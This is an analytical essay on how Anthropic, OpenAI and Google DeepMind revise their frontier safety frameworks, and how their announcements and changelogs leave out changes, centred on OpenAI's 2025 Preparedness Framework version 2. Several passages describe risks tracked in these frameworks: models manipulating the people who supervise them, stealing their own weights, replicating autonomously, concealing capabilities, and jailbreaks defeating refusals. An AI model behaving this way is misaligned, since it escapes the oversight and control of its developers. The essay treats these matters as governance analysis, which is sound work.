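# Changes that AI developers left out of their own summaries of safety policy revisions

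## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the summaries published with them

A safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what safeguards it will require before it trains those models further or releases them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). All three companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily and have since revised them. They usually publish a blog post or a list of changes with each revision, but these summaries do not always mention every change in what the company has promised.

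In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023) used much the same figures in version 1.0 of its RSP, and counted only harm that would not have happened without the model. Developers mostly address other harms, such as biased answers and fake images, in separate policies.

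### What a framework contains

A framework starts from a list of risk categories, and most of the developer's duties apply only to the dangers on that list. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. The dangers the frameworks most often listed were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

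Nine of the twelve companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's second version has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

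Anthropic called its numbered tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time of the first RSP, needed only ASL-2 measures. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3.

Safety frameworks also require developers to test whether models have crossed the thresholds, and some specify how often. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical essay, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework called for tests each time "effective compute" (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

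Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data, and it affects both how thoroughly and when developers need to test. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens. The model may look harmless under ordinary prompting, but someone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could train the refusals away and add specialist material. The model might then be much more useful for causing harm than the tests suggested. For this reason, OpenAI undertook in the Beta to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, without safeguards. A developer that tests only the public version may underestimate what the model can do and conclude, in good faith, that it has not crossed a threshold.

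Then come the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two kinds: security measures to prevent the theft of weights, and deployment measures to control access to a dangerous ability once the model is in use. Beyond these lies the option of stopping. Under the Beta, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, came out at "medium" or below on a four-step scale, and could develop it further only at "high" or below. Anthropic's original commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. (GovAI is a research centre on AI governance.)

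The last component of a framework sets out who makes decisions and who may amend the framework. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Proposed amendments go through the same process, so the chief executive, who is bound by the framework's limits, can also approve changes to them unless the board objects. When Anthropic announced its first RSP, it required board approval for changes.

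### From the first framework to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023, with help from METR, then called ARC Evals, in writing it. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general idea. Under such a policy, a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, and presented these policies as a first step that companies could take on their own.

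OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework (Beta) on December 18, 2023. Google DeepMind was third. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024. Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

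Four days later the practice became close to an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it would keep risks below them, and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model at all. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, and twelve developers had published frameworks.

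One sentence in the Seoul text deals with revisions. The companies' approaches may evolve, it allows, and in that case they will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This is a real promise, and it covers reasons as well as facts. But it sets no standard of completeness. A company that changed ten duties and explained the three it thought most interesting could argue that it had provided transparency, and the text gives a critic little to answer with. (Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since written rules of their own on these documents.)

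### Why developers revise, and who reads the result

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. The science of testing AI models was very young when the first ones appeared, and the developers knew it. OpenAI called the Beta's risk levels "speculative" and expected to update them frequently. Anthropic told readers of version 1.0 that its commitments would evolve. Some faults also become apparent only when a framework is in use. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that, after a year under the RSP, it found that some of its rules were ambiguous and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. A threshold may describe the wrong ability, or a test may stop being informative because every new model passes it. Because the field changes so fast, a framework that stayed the same for three years would be more worrying than one that changed.

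Developers also have reasons for revising a framework that they would be less keen to publicize. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that loosely worded thresholds give a developer room to interpret its way out of expensive measures. Whoever drafts the next version has the same incentive to avoid them. Replacing a rigid rule with a flexible one may be sensible engineering and may also spare the company an inconvenient deadline, and outsiders cannot tell from the wording which purpose it served.

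Outsiders who want to judge the changes for themselves have a lot to read. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, runs to about 6,400 characters, while the framework itself runs to about 69,600. To find out what changed, a reader also has to go through the 27-page Beta and match up passages that OpenAI rearranged and renamed. Most people, including most journalists and many policy staff, probably read only the announcement.

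### Announcement, changelog, redline

An announcement is the blog post or web page entry in which a developer presents a revision. It is the best source for the company's reasons but a poor source for a full list of changes, because its writers have to choose a few points and are also presenting their employer to the public. OpenAI opens its post by promising "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements", which one would expect whether or not some other requirement had become weaker.

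A changelog is the developer's own list of changes, usually an appendix to the new version. It tends to be drier and more complete than other summaries, but it is still a selection. OpenAI's lists twelve items under the words "Key changes include", which implies that there may be others. Anthropic went further in April 2026, promising to log all further changes both on its policy page and in a changelog within the policy. The entry containing that promise describes two clarifications and then mentions "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity elsewhere". Anyone who reads only the entry has to trust that Anthropic sorted those edits correctly.

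A redline is a copy of the new version that marks every insertion and deletion against the old one. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide which changes are important enough to include. In late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline would perhaps not have helped much with 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, since nearly every line would be marked.

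Redlines are also limited because they mark only changed wording, and even a small revision can alter the effect of unmarked passages. For example, if a company must test every "covered model" before release and it narrows the definition of that term on page 2, the testing duty on page 9 applies to fewer models, though page 9 has no marks. A redline also gives no reasons for the changes, and it may show a paragraph that has only moved as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another.

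### How to check a claim of omission

To show that a summary left something out, a critic must first quote the old duty and the new one. Critics who don't search the whole new document before doing this will eventually report an omission that didn't happen, because a duty removed from one chapter may have moved to an appendix under another name.

A change is consequential if it lets the developer do something the old text ruled out, which weakens the developer's duty, or requires something the developer could previously skip, which strengthens it. Some changes do both, such as replacing a fixed number with case-by-case judgment that might turn out stricter for some models and laxer for others.

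Only then does the summary come in. There are four levels of disclosure, according to where a reader can learn of the change:

1. The announcement states it.
2. Only the changelog, or a note in the policy, states it.
3. The developer refers to it only in wording that hides its effect.
4. A reader can find it only by comparing the old text with the new.

A change's level depends on the easiest place to find it stated plainly. If the blog post obscures a change but the changelog states it clearly, the change belongs at level 2. A change that appears only in a redline belongs at level 4, because a redline is that same comparison of versions, already done.

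In an invented example, a developer's framework requires it to "test every three months", and the next version requires it to "test regularly". The developer promises "more flexible testing" in the announcement and repeats the phrase in the changelog.

Under the old text, a company that finished its tests on January 1 had to test again by April 1. If it missed that deadline, anyone who knew its test dates could say that it had broken its policy. The new text sets no deadline. The company could test in January and not again until November, call that regular, and be hard to refute. The change is consequential because it weakens the company's duty, though the company's practice may not change. It might test every month, but nothing in the framework would oblige it to. Such vagueness is common in real frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve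 of them, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

The announcement's phrase "more flexible testing" is accurate and refers to the right part of the document. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the company will use a wider range of tests, or will test sooner when a model improves quickly, and would have no reason to suspect that the company has dropped the deadline. The change therefore belongs at level 3. It would be at level 1 if the company had written "we no longer commit to testing every three months" in the announcement, at level 2 if that sentence had appeared only in the changelog, and at level 4 if neither document had mentioned testing.

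The comparison cannot show whether the company meant to conceal anything, since all summaries leave things out. The person who wrote the post may have asked the safety team for a short description and received "more flexible testing" from colleagues who were thinking of better tests and hardly noticed that they had deleted a deadline. They may also have noticed and thought it unimportant. The company published the new text for anyone to read, which is some evidence against concealment, but it may have counted on nobody reading it. Choosing between these explanations would require other evidence, such as drafts, internal messages or testimony from the people involved. Whatever the reason for the omission, readers of the post come away with a mistaken idea of the company's duties.

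## OpenAI, April 2025: the dropped persuasion category and the competitor clause, which were disclosed

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, two changes drew most of the criticism. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, and it allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Each change has its own bullet point in OpenAI's announcement and its own entry in the changelog (items 4 and 11 of Appendix A), so both belong at level 1, although they are sometimes cited as changes that OpenAI hid. Some lesser-known changes made the same day were harder to find.

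### Persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks tracked in the Beta, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded a model by how persuasive it could be at almost no cost. A Low model was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a Medium one matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A High model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

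The Beta includes a worked scenario in which a newly trained model reaches High for persuasion. In the scenario, OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium, and tightens security to prevent theft by, for example, foreign disinformation groups. One of the Beta's sample tests is whether a model could talk OpenAI's own employees into trying to copy its weights to a new location.

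Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar for deaths, grave injuries or economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, the same people could not bring about the outcome at that scale or cost.
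5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they fail, an omission that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes. Measurability is probably not the reason, since OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for over a year and, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had already reached Medium. Severity is the best guess, because the sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the framework's definition of severe harm. A manipulated election may be a disaster, but the harm is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The fifth criterion could also rule persuasion out, because a society can in principle notice propaganda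 and answer it.

Neither explanation is quite enough. Version 2 also has a second tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work on threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about) and better tests for these capabilities. It put five capabilities in this tier but left persuasion out, which implies a stronger judgment than that persuasion fails one of the five criteria, and OpenAI did not defend that stronger judgment.

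OpenAI said in both the announcement and the changelog that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI added that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions and mentioned its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work.

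None of these measures is a test that a model must pass before release. OpenAI could now release a model that the Beta would have graded High or even Critical for persuasion, with no safeguards against that ability, and still comply with its framework. The change is therefore consequential, even though OpenAI announced it openly.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the fifth criterion, and thought it didn't work. Mowshowitz accepted the idea behind the criterion, that a developer has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But an extremely persuasive model, he argued, may talk people out of wanting to undo its influence, or convince them that it is not especially persuasive. On this view, a society-wide response might be enough for Medium-level persuasion,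 but hardly for a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another close reader of these frameworks, approved of removing the persuasion category in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stein-Perlman was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but much less about models that change people's views, which had been the category's main focus.

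Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman disagree less than they appear to. The Beta grouped two dangers under one heading: cheap, large-scale political persuasion, and a model that manipulates the people around it, including those supposed to supervise it. Mowshowitz's argument from irreversibility is much stronger for the second danger, which Stein-Perlman did not dismiss. Usage rules and monitoring seem a defensible substitute for pre-release tests when the risk is ordinary propaganda, but they would be a poor defence against a model that can manipulate the people who do the monitoring.

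Parts of the second danger reappear in version 2. The Research Category "Undermining Safeguards" includes deception, and the definition of "Long-range Autonomy" mentions successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Neither has a capability threshold. The Beta had explicitly placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcement or the changelog what would happen to them. A reader has to compare the two texts to notice this, so this detail belongs at level 4, although the rest of the change belongs at level 1.

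### The competitor clause

The competitor clause is in section 4.3 of version 2, under the heading "Marginal risk". Marginal risk is the danger a model adds when other dangerous models already exist. Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and lets anyone download it. If OpenAI keeps strict identity checks on an equally capable model, the checks will prevent little harm, because an attacker can use the rival's model instead.

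The trigger is that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires, though only in the capability area concerned, and only on these conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
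- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The announcement gives a shorter but similar version of the clause. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", and listed most of the conditions. The policy itself is slightly broader, since it also applies when a rival has developed such a system but not released it. OpenAI also left its promise to share information out of the announcement, although including it would have made the clause look better.

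Neither the blog post nor the changelog uses the word "lower". But nobody would need these conditions to raise safeguards, so an attentive reader of the blog post could tell that the adjustment would be downward. A reader of the changelog could not, because in item 11 OpenAI writes only of keeping its safeguards responsible and "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry" after a rival's High or Critical system comes out, with no hint that it might relax anything. On that wording alone, the clause would belong at level 3. The blog post was clearer than the changelog, though one would expect the opposite.

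Stein-Perlman thought the section was good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but argues that a promise to relax them publicly and share evidence is better than the alternative. A company under commercial pressure may cut its safeguards whether or not its policy allows it, and the clause gives it an approved way to admit doing so. Mowshowitz also saw some merit in the incentives, because using the clause would require OpenAI to draw attention to another developer's recklessness and admit a lapse from its own standard.

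The first objection to the clause is that OpenAI confirms the trigger, assesses the overall risk and compares the two sets of safeguards without needing any outsider to agree. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, conclude that version 2 allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so". The chief executive has the final say unless the board steps in, so how strictly the conditions in section 4.3 are applied depends on the people who judge whether OpenAI has met them.

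Those judgments would also be hard to check, because a developer rarely knows in detail how a rival protects its models, and outsiders usually know less. Mowshowitz worried that two companies could each call the other reckless, and that OpenAI might cite a competitor whose model was well behind its own. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* suggests having a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include all of the rival's and more. It also suggests requiring OpenAI to name the rival.

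The minimum that OpenAI must exceed depends on the other developer's safeguards. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI can be more protective while doing very little. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent that, but it gets easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous. With several capable models already in circulation, each developer may conclude in good faith that relaxing its own safeguards adds hardly anything to the total risk. If they all relaxed their safeguards for that reason, the total could reach a level none of them would have accepted at the start.

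OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause since. The policy doesn't specify where the public acknowledgment must appear, so there could be one in a model's technical report, but none seems to have attracted notice. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it responded by requiring stronger safeguards. The clause may not last in its present form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

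Section 4.2 of version 2 could have a similar effect less conspicuously. It lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, including the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because rivals' models are already deployed. OpenAI would not have to acknowledge this publicly, since the conditions of section 4.3 apply only to adjustments made under that section. The changelog's only reference to this factor is a phrase about "the context of other systems available on the market", which I don't consider a plain statement of it.

 

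### Changes stated only in the changelog or in a note

In the Beta, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills would rehearse fast-moving emergencies so that the organization had default responses ready, and would test how those responses held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". In item 10 of the version 2 changelog, OpenAI says it will "deprioritize" the drills in favour of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. "Deprioritize" suggests that drills will continue at a lower priority, but version 2 doesn't require any. Red-teaming isn't much of a substitute, because it can show whether a filter stops a dangerous request but not whether executives will take a model offline just before a product launch. OpenAI did not mention drills in the announcement, so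 the change belongs at level 2.

The change in item 9 was probably an improvement. Under the Beta, OpenAI tested a model's capabilities with and without safeguards, and the result with safeguards decided whether it could deploy the model. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" in the changelog and promises to assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. Stein-Perlman agreed that the old method was inadequate. A model with safeguards will usually refuse a dangerous question asked directly, so it scores as harmless even though a determined user can get around the refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the model's training). The Beta did mention testing the "worst known case" for safeguarded models too, so a conscientious team might have included jailbreaks.

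However, the old method produced a grade, and OpenAI could not release a model graded above Medium. Under version 2, the advisory group instead asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a better question but leaves more to judgment. OpenAI's announcement described the new Safeguards Reports that support this judgment but did not mention the tests they replaced. This change also belongs at level 2.

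The change to the old Model Autonomy category is the easiest to misread. In the Beta, a model reached Critical in that category if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights despite the security in place at the time, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. Any one of these would trigger the Beta's limit on further development.

In version 2, OpenAI split the category in three. AI Self-improvement became a tracked category with High and Critical thresholds. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became a Research Category, as did Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. Mowshowitz disagreed, pointing to recent evidence that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. A model that can survive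 and copy itself in the wild no longer crosses a threshold because of that ability. Version 2 suggests responding to such a model by making replication a tracked category, which it effectively was before.

OpenAI explained the split clearly in a box on page 7 of the framework, under the heading "Changes to Tracked Categories in version 2", which puts the change at level 2. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it was "introducing" a set of Research Categories, and listed the two autonomy risks among them. It used the same verb in the changelog. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to the research tier, and it did mention that move in the changelog.

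### How the press reported the revision

Reporters covered the disclosed changes immediately. Axios reported the end of persuasion testing on the day of the announcement. The next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) led their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, with this change and attributed the news to OpenAI. They quoted Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, who objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks.

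Coverage of the competitor clause was less exact. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but that sentence left out all the conditions. The Decoder included the condition that overall risk must not increase. The Fortune article also quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the critic Gary Marcus, who both warned of a race to the bottom. OpenAI had used the same phrase in the policy to explain why it would stay more protective than the rival.

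Another contrast in the same article makes the revision look more drastic than it was. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with High capabilities if it was suitably protected, as in the Beta's persuasion scenario.

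News outlets presented the demotion of autonomous replication as an addition. Axios reported that OpenAI was "adding new categories for models that could self-replicate or conceal their capabilities", and Fortune mentioned experts who praised a stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. Both accounts are natural readings of the announcement, but they omit that replication had been one of the Beta's grounds for a Critical rating.

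The word "quietly" in the coverage came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn correctly reported that Adler was writing about tests of fine-tuned models. But they placed the quotation after their account of the persuasion and competitor changes, and immediately before the critics of the persuasion decision. Someone who remembers the headline and the word "quietly" will probably assume that the word described what the headline reported.

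## OpenAI, April 2025: the testing and audit duties the summaries left out

Adler's complaint was about OpenAI's promise in the Beta to test models after fine-tuning them for misuse. OpenAI narrowed that promise in version 2 and did not say so plainly in the announcement or the changelog. It also dropped a fixed interval for testing, a promise of independent audits and a standing search for unforeseen risks. It reworded most of its capability thresholds, making some stricter and others looser.

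The changelog in Appendix A of OpenAI's second version has twelve items. Items 1 to 5 cover which capabilities OpenAI tracks and how it sets thresholds for them. Item 6 covers getting the best performance out of a model in tests. Items 7 to 9 cover safeguards and the reports on them, item 10 safety drills, item 11 rivals' models, and item 12 who decides. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions fine-tuning, audits, forecasts or compute. Appendix A is therefore an incomplete record of the revision, although OpenAI never claimed that it was complete.

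### Tests on models fine-tuned for misuse

In the Beta, OpenAI wanted its test results to reflect the "worst known case". It would test base models with carefully written prompts, and would also test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" that had no safeguards. A misuse vector is a route to harm, such as writing phishing emails or making a nerve agent. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's ability in one risk category than other methods do.

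Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can show whether a model looks harmless only because it hasn't learned to apply its knowledge to the task. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of virology papers but gives generic advice when asked why a lab procedure failed. The testers then fine-tune it on several hundred worked examples of failed procedures. If its success rate rises from 20% to 70%, most of the ability was probably there already, and anyone with the weights and a modest budget could bring it out too. If the rate barely moves, the developer has much better evidence that the model is safe.

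Adler had made the case for such tests in an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, which argues that companies underestimate their models' risks if they don't test these task-specific versions. Only OpenAI had promised to test them, and Adler called its vision "truly laudable and great". One reader, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them, and that everyone had agreed it eventually would. Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in house and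 don't seem to test those either.

In version 2, OpenAI promises to estimate what a particular adversary could get out of the model it plans to deploy. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They adjust these measures to the access they expect an attacker to have. OpenAI's example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

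OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models private, so the example usually doesn't apply. It is only an example, though, and testing fine-tuned versions would also make sense where OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI recognizes that enabling fine-tuning may call for a new assessment, but it doesn't promise that the assessment will include a version fine-tuned for misuse.

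One reasonable argument for the new rule is that someone who can reach a model only through ChatGPT cannot retrain it, so a test on a retrained version overstates what that person could do. The tests are also expensive. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes a Financial Times report of April 2025, mentions custom datasets, outside experts and the fine-tuning itself.

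However, the argument assumes that nobody steals the weights. Version 2 requires OpenAI to apply its High security controls once it determines that a model has High capability. A model that would reach High only after fine-tuning might not trigger those controls, even though a thief could fine-tune it. Under the Beta, tests without safeguards, including tests of fine-tuned versions, were meant to guide how tightly OpenAI secured the model.

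OpenAI did test fine-tuned versions of a model in a case that fits its example. Before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past the framework's thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

### Whether item 6 disclosed the change

The best defence of the changelog is item 6, in which OpenAI says it is providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", meaning how it gets a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI adds that it will "consider a range of techniques" to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This accurately describes section 3.1, where the new rule on fine-tuning appears, and a specialist might notice that "expected" makes the tests depend on what OpenAI thinks attackers can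 do.

But "more detail" suggests that OpenAI added something, and a company can consider fine-tuning and decide against it. Someone who read only item 6 would probably conclude that the tests had become more demanding. In some respects they had, since the Beta did not mention scaffolds or the highest system settings for these tests. But the reader would not learn that OpenAI had withdrawn a general promise of fine-tuned tests. The change belongs at level 3.

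Footnote 6 of version 2 also mentions fine-tuning, but it covers models derived from an earlier model, whereas the Beta's promise was about versions that OpenAI would create for testing. The footnote applies to models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, by distillation (training a model to imitate another, usually larger one) or by quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run). If the earlier model was below High, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

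The footnote is sensible for a quantized copy, which is usually slightly weaker than the original. It is harder to defend for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning is a standard way to raise a particular ability. If OpenAI never tested a fine-tuned version of the original, then the original's rating below High gives limited reassurance about models fine-tuned from it.

### Adler's criticism and OpenAI's answers

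Adler's post on X was milder than the phrase "quietly reducing its safety commitments" suggests. Goldman and Kahn reported that Adler was "overall happy" to see the update and pointed out that it had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required". According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned tests were necessary, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. Either way, Adler wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment".

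OpenAI does not appear to have answered this publicly, though it defended related aspects of its testing that month. Responding to the Financial Times report, Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said there was no standardized requirement for processes like fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. There was no industry standard, but in the Beta, which was still in force at the time, OpenAI had promised to run such tests.

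OpenAI's other answer concerned GPT-4.1, which it released without a safety report in the same week as version 2, saying it was not a frontier model. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran over 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policies, a spokesperson pointed to passages in version 2 about severe harms and about which deployments the framework covers. That was a fair response to SplxAI's results, which came from a financial-advice chatbot that ignored its operator's rules and had little to do with mass casualties. But the answer did not address whether OpenAI had withdrawn a promise.

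### When OpenAI has to test

In the Beta, OpenAI said it would run its tests as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including before, during and after training. At a minimum, it would test "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

OpenAI didn't define effective compute, but the term usually means computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses 1.5 times as much computing power on a new model as on the last one, and its methods are 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 2.25 times, which is enough to trigger the tests. If a model had a hundred times the effective compute of its predecessor, OpenAI would have to run six rounds of tests, one at each doubling. The sixfold interval in Google DeepMind's first framework would have required two rounds.

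Version 2 has no such interval. OpenAI must test every covered model before deployment, and a new or updated deployment counts as covered if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI picks a checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) to assess. Both rules require a test only if OpenAI already suspects that a model may be dangerous, whereas the doubling rule applied regardless of what anyone expected. If OpenAI underestimates a model, the test that would have corrected the mistake may not happen.

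OpenAI may have had a good reason for dropping this requirement. It explained in version 2 that advances in reasoning had made it possible to unlock new capabilities with less training, so training compute had become a poorer guide to what a model can do. A company that releases models frequently and tests each of them may also test more often than the Beta required. The new scope covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and significant agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Stein-Perlman welcomed this broad scope in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

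Even if compute had become a poor trigger for testing, OpenAI could have added a better one and kept the doubling rule as a minimum. Removing the rule matters most for a model that OpenAI develops for months without releasing, because there is no launch date by which it must be tested.

One bullet point in OpenAI's announcement begins "Scalable evaluations to support more frequent testing". It describes automated tests that can keep up with a faster pace of releases, though a reader could easily take it as a promise to test more often. Item 6 of the changelog defines the same tests, but neither summary describes the rule on when OpenAI must use them. The loss of the interval belongs at level 4.

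### Who checks the results

In the Beta, OpenAI wrote that the tests behind its Scorecard of risk ratings, along with the corresponding safeguards, "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The auditors would either reproduce the findings or review the method. The stated purpose was to ensure accurate reporting, so the audits would have checked OpenAI's account of its own tests.

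Even the Beta's promise of audits had gaps. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, and the chief executive could overrule its recommendation. In both of the Beta's worked scenarios, an audit confirms that the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI added in parentheses that this assumed it could find qualified and effective auditors. A company could have postponed its first audit for a long time without clearly breaking this rule, but it could not have said that audits were optional.

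Under version 2, OpenAI decides in every case whether outsiders review its work, and its own early results inform that decision. It will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside stress tests of safeguards, which OpenAI may seek particularly for models above High. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions on its evidence.

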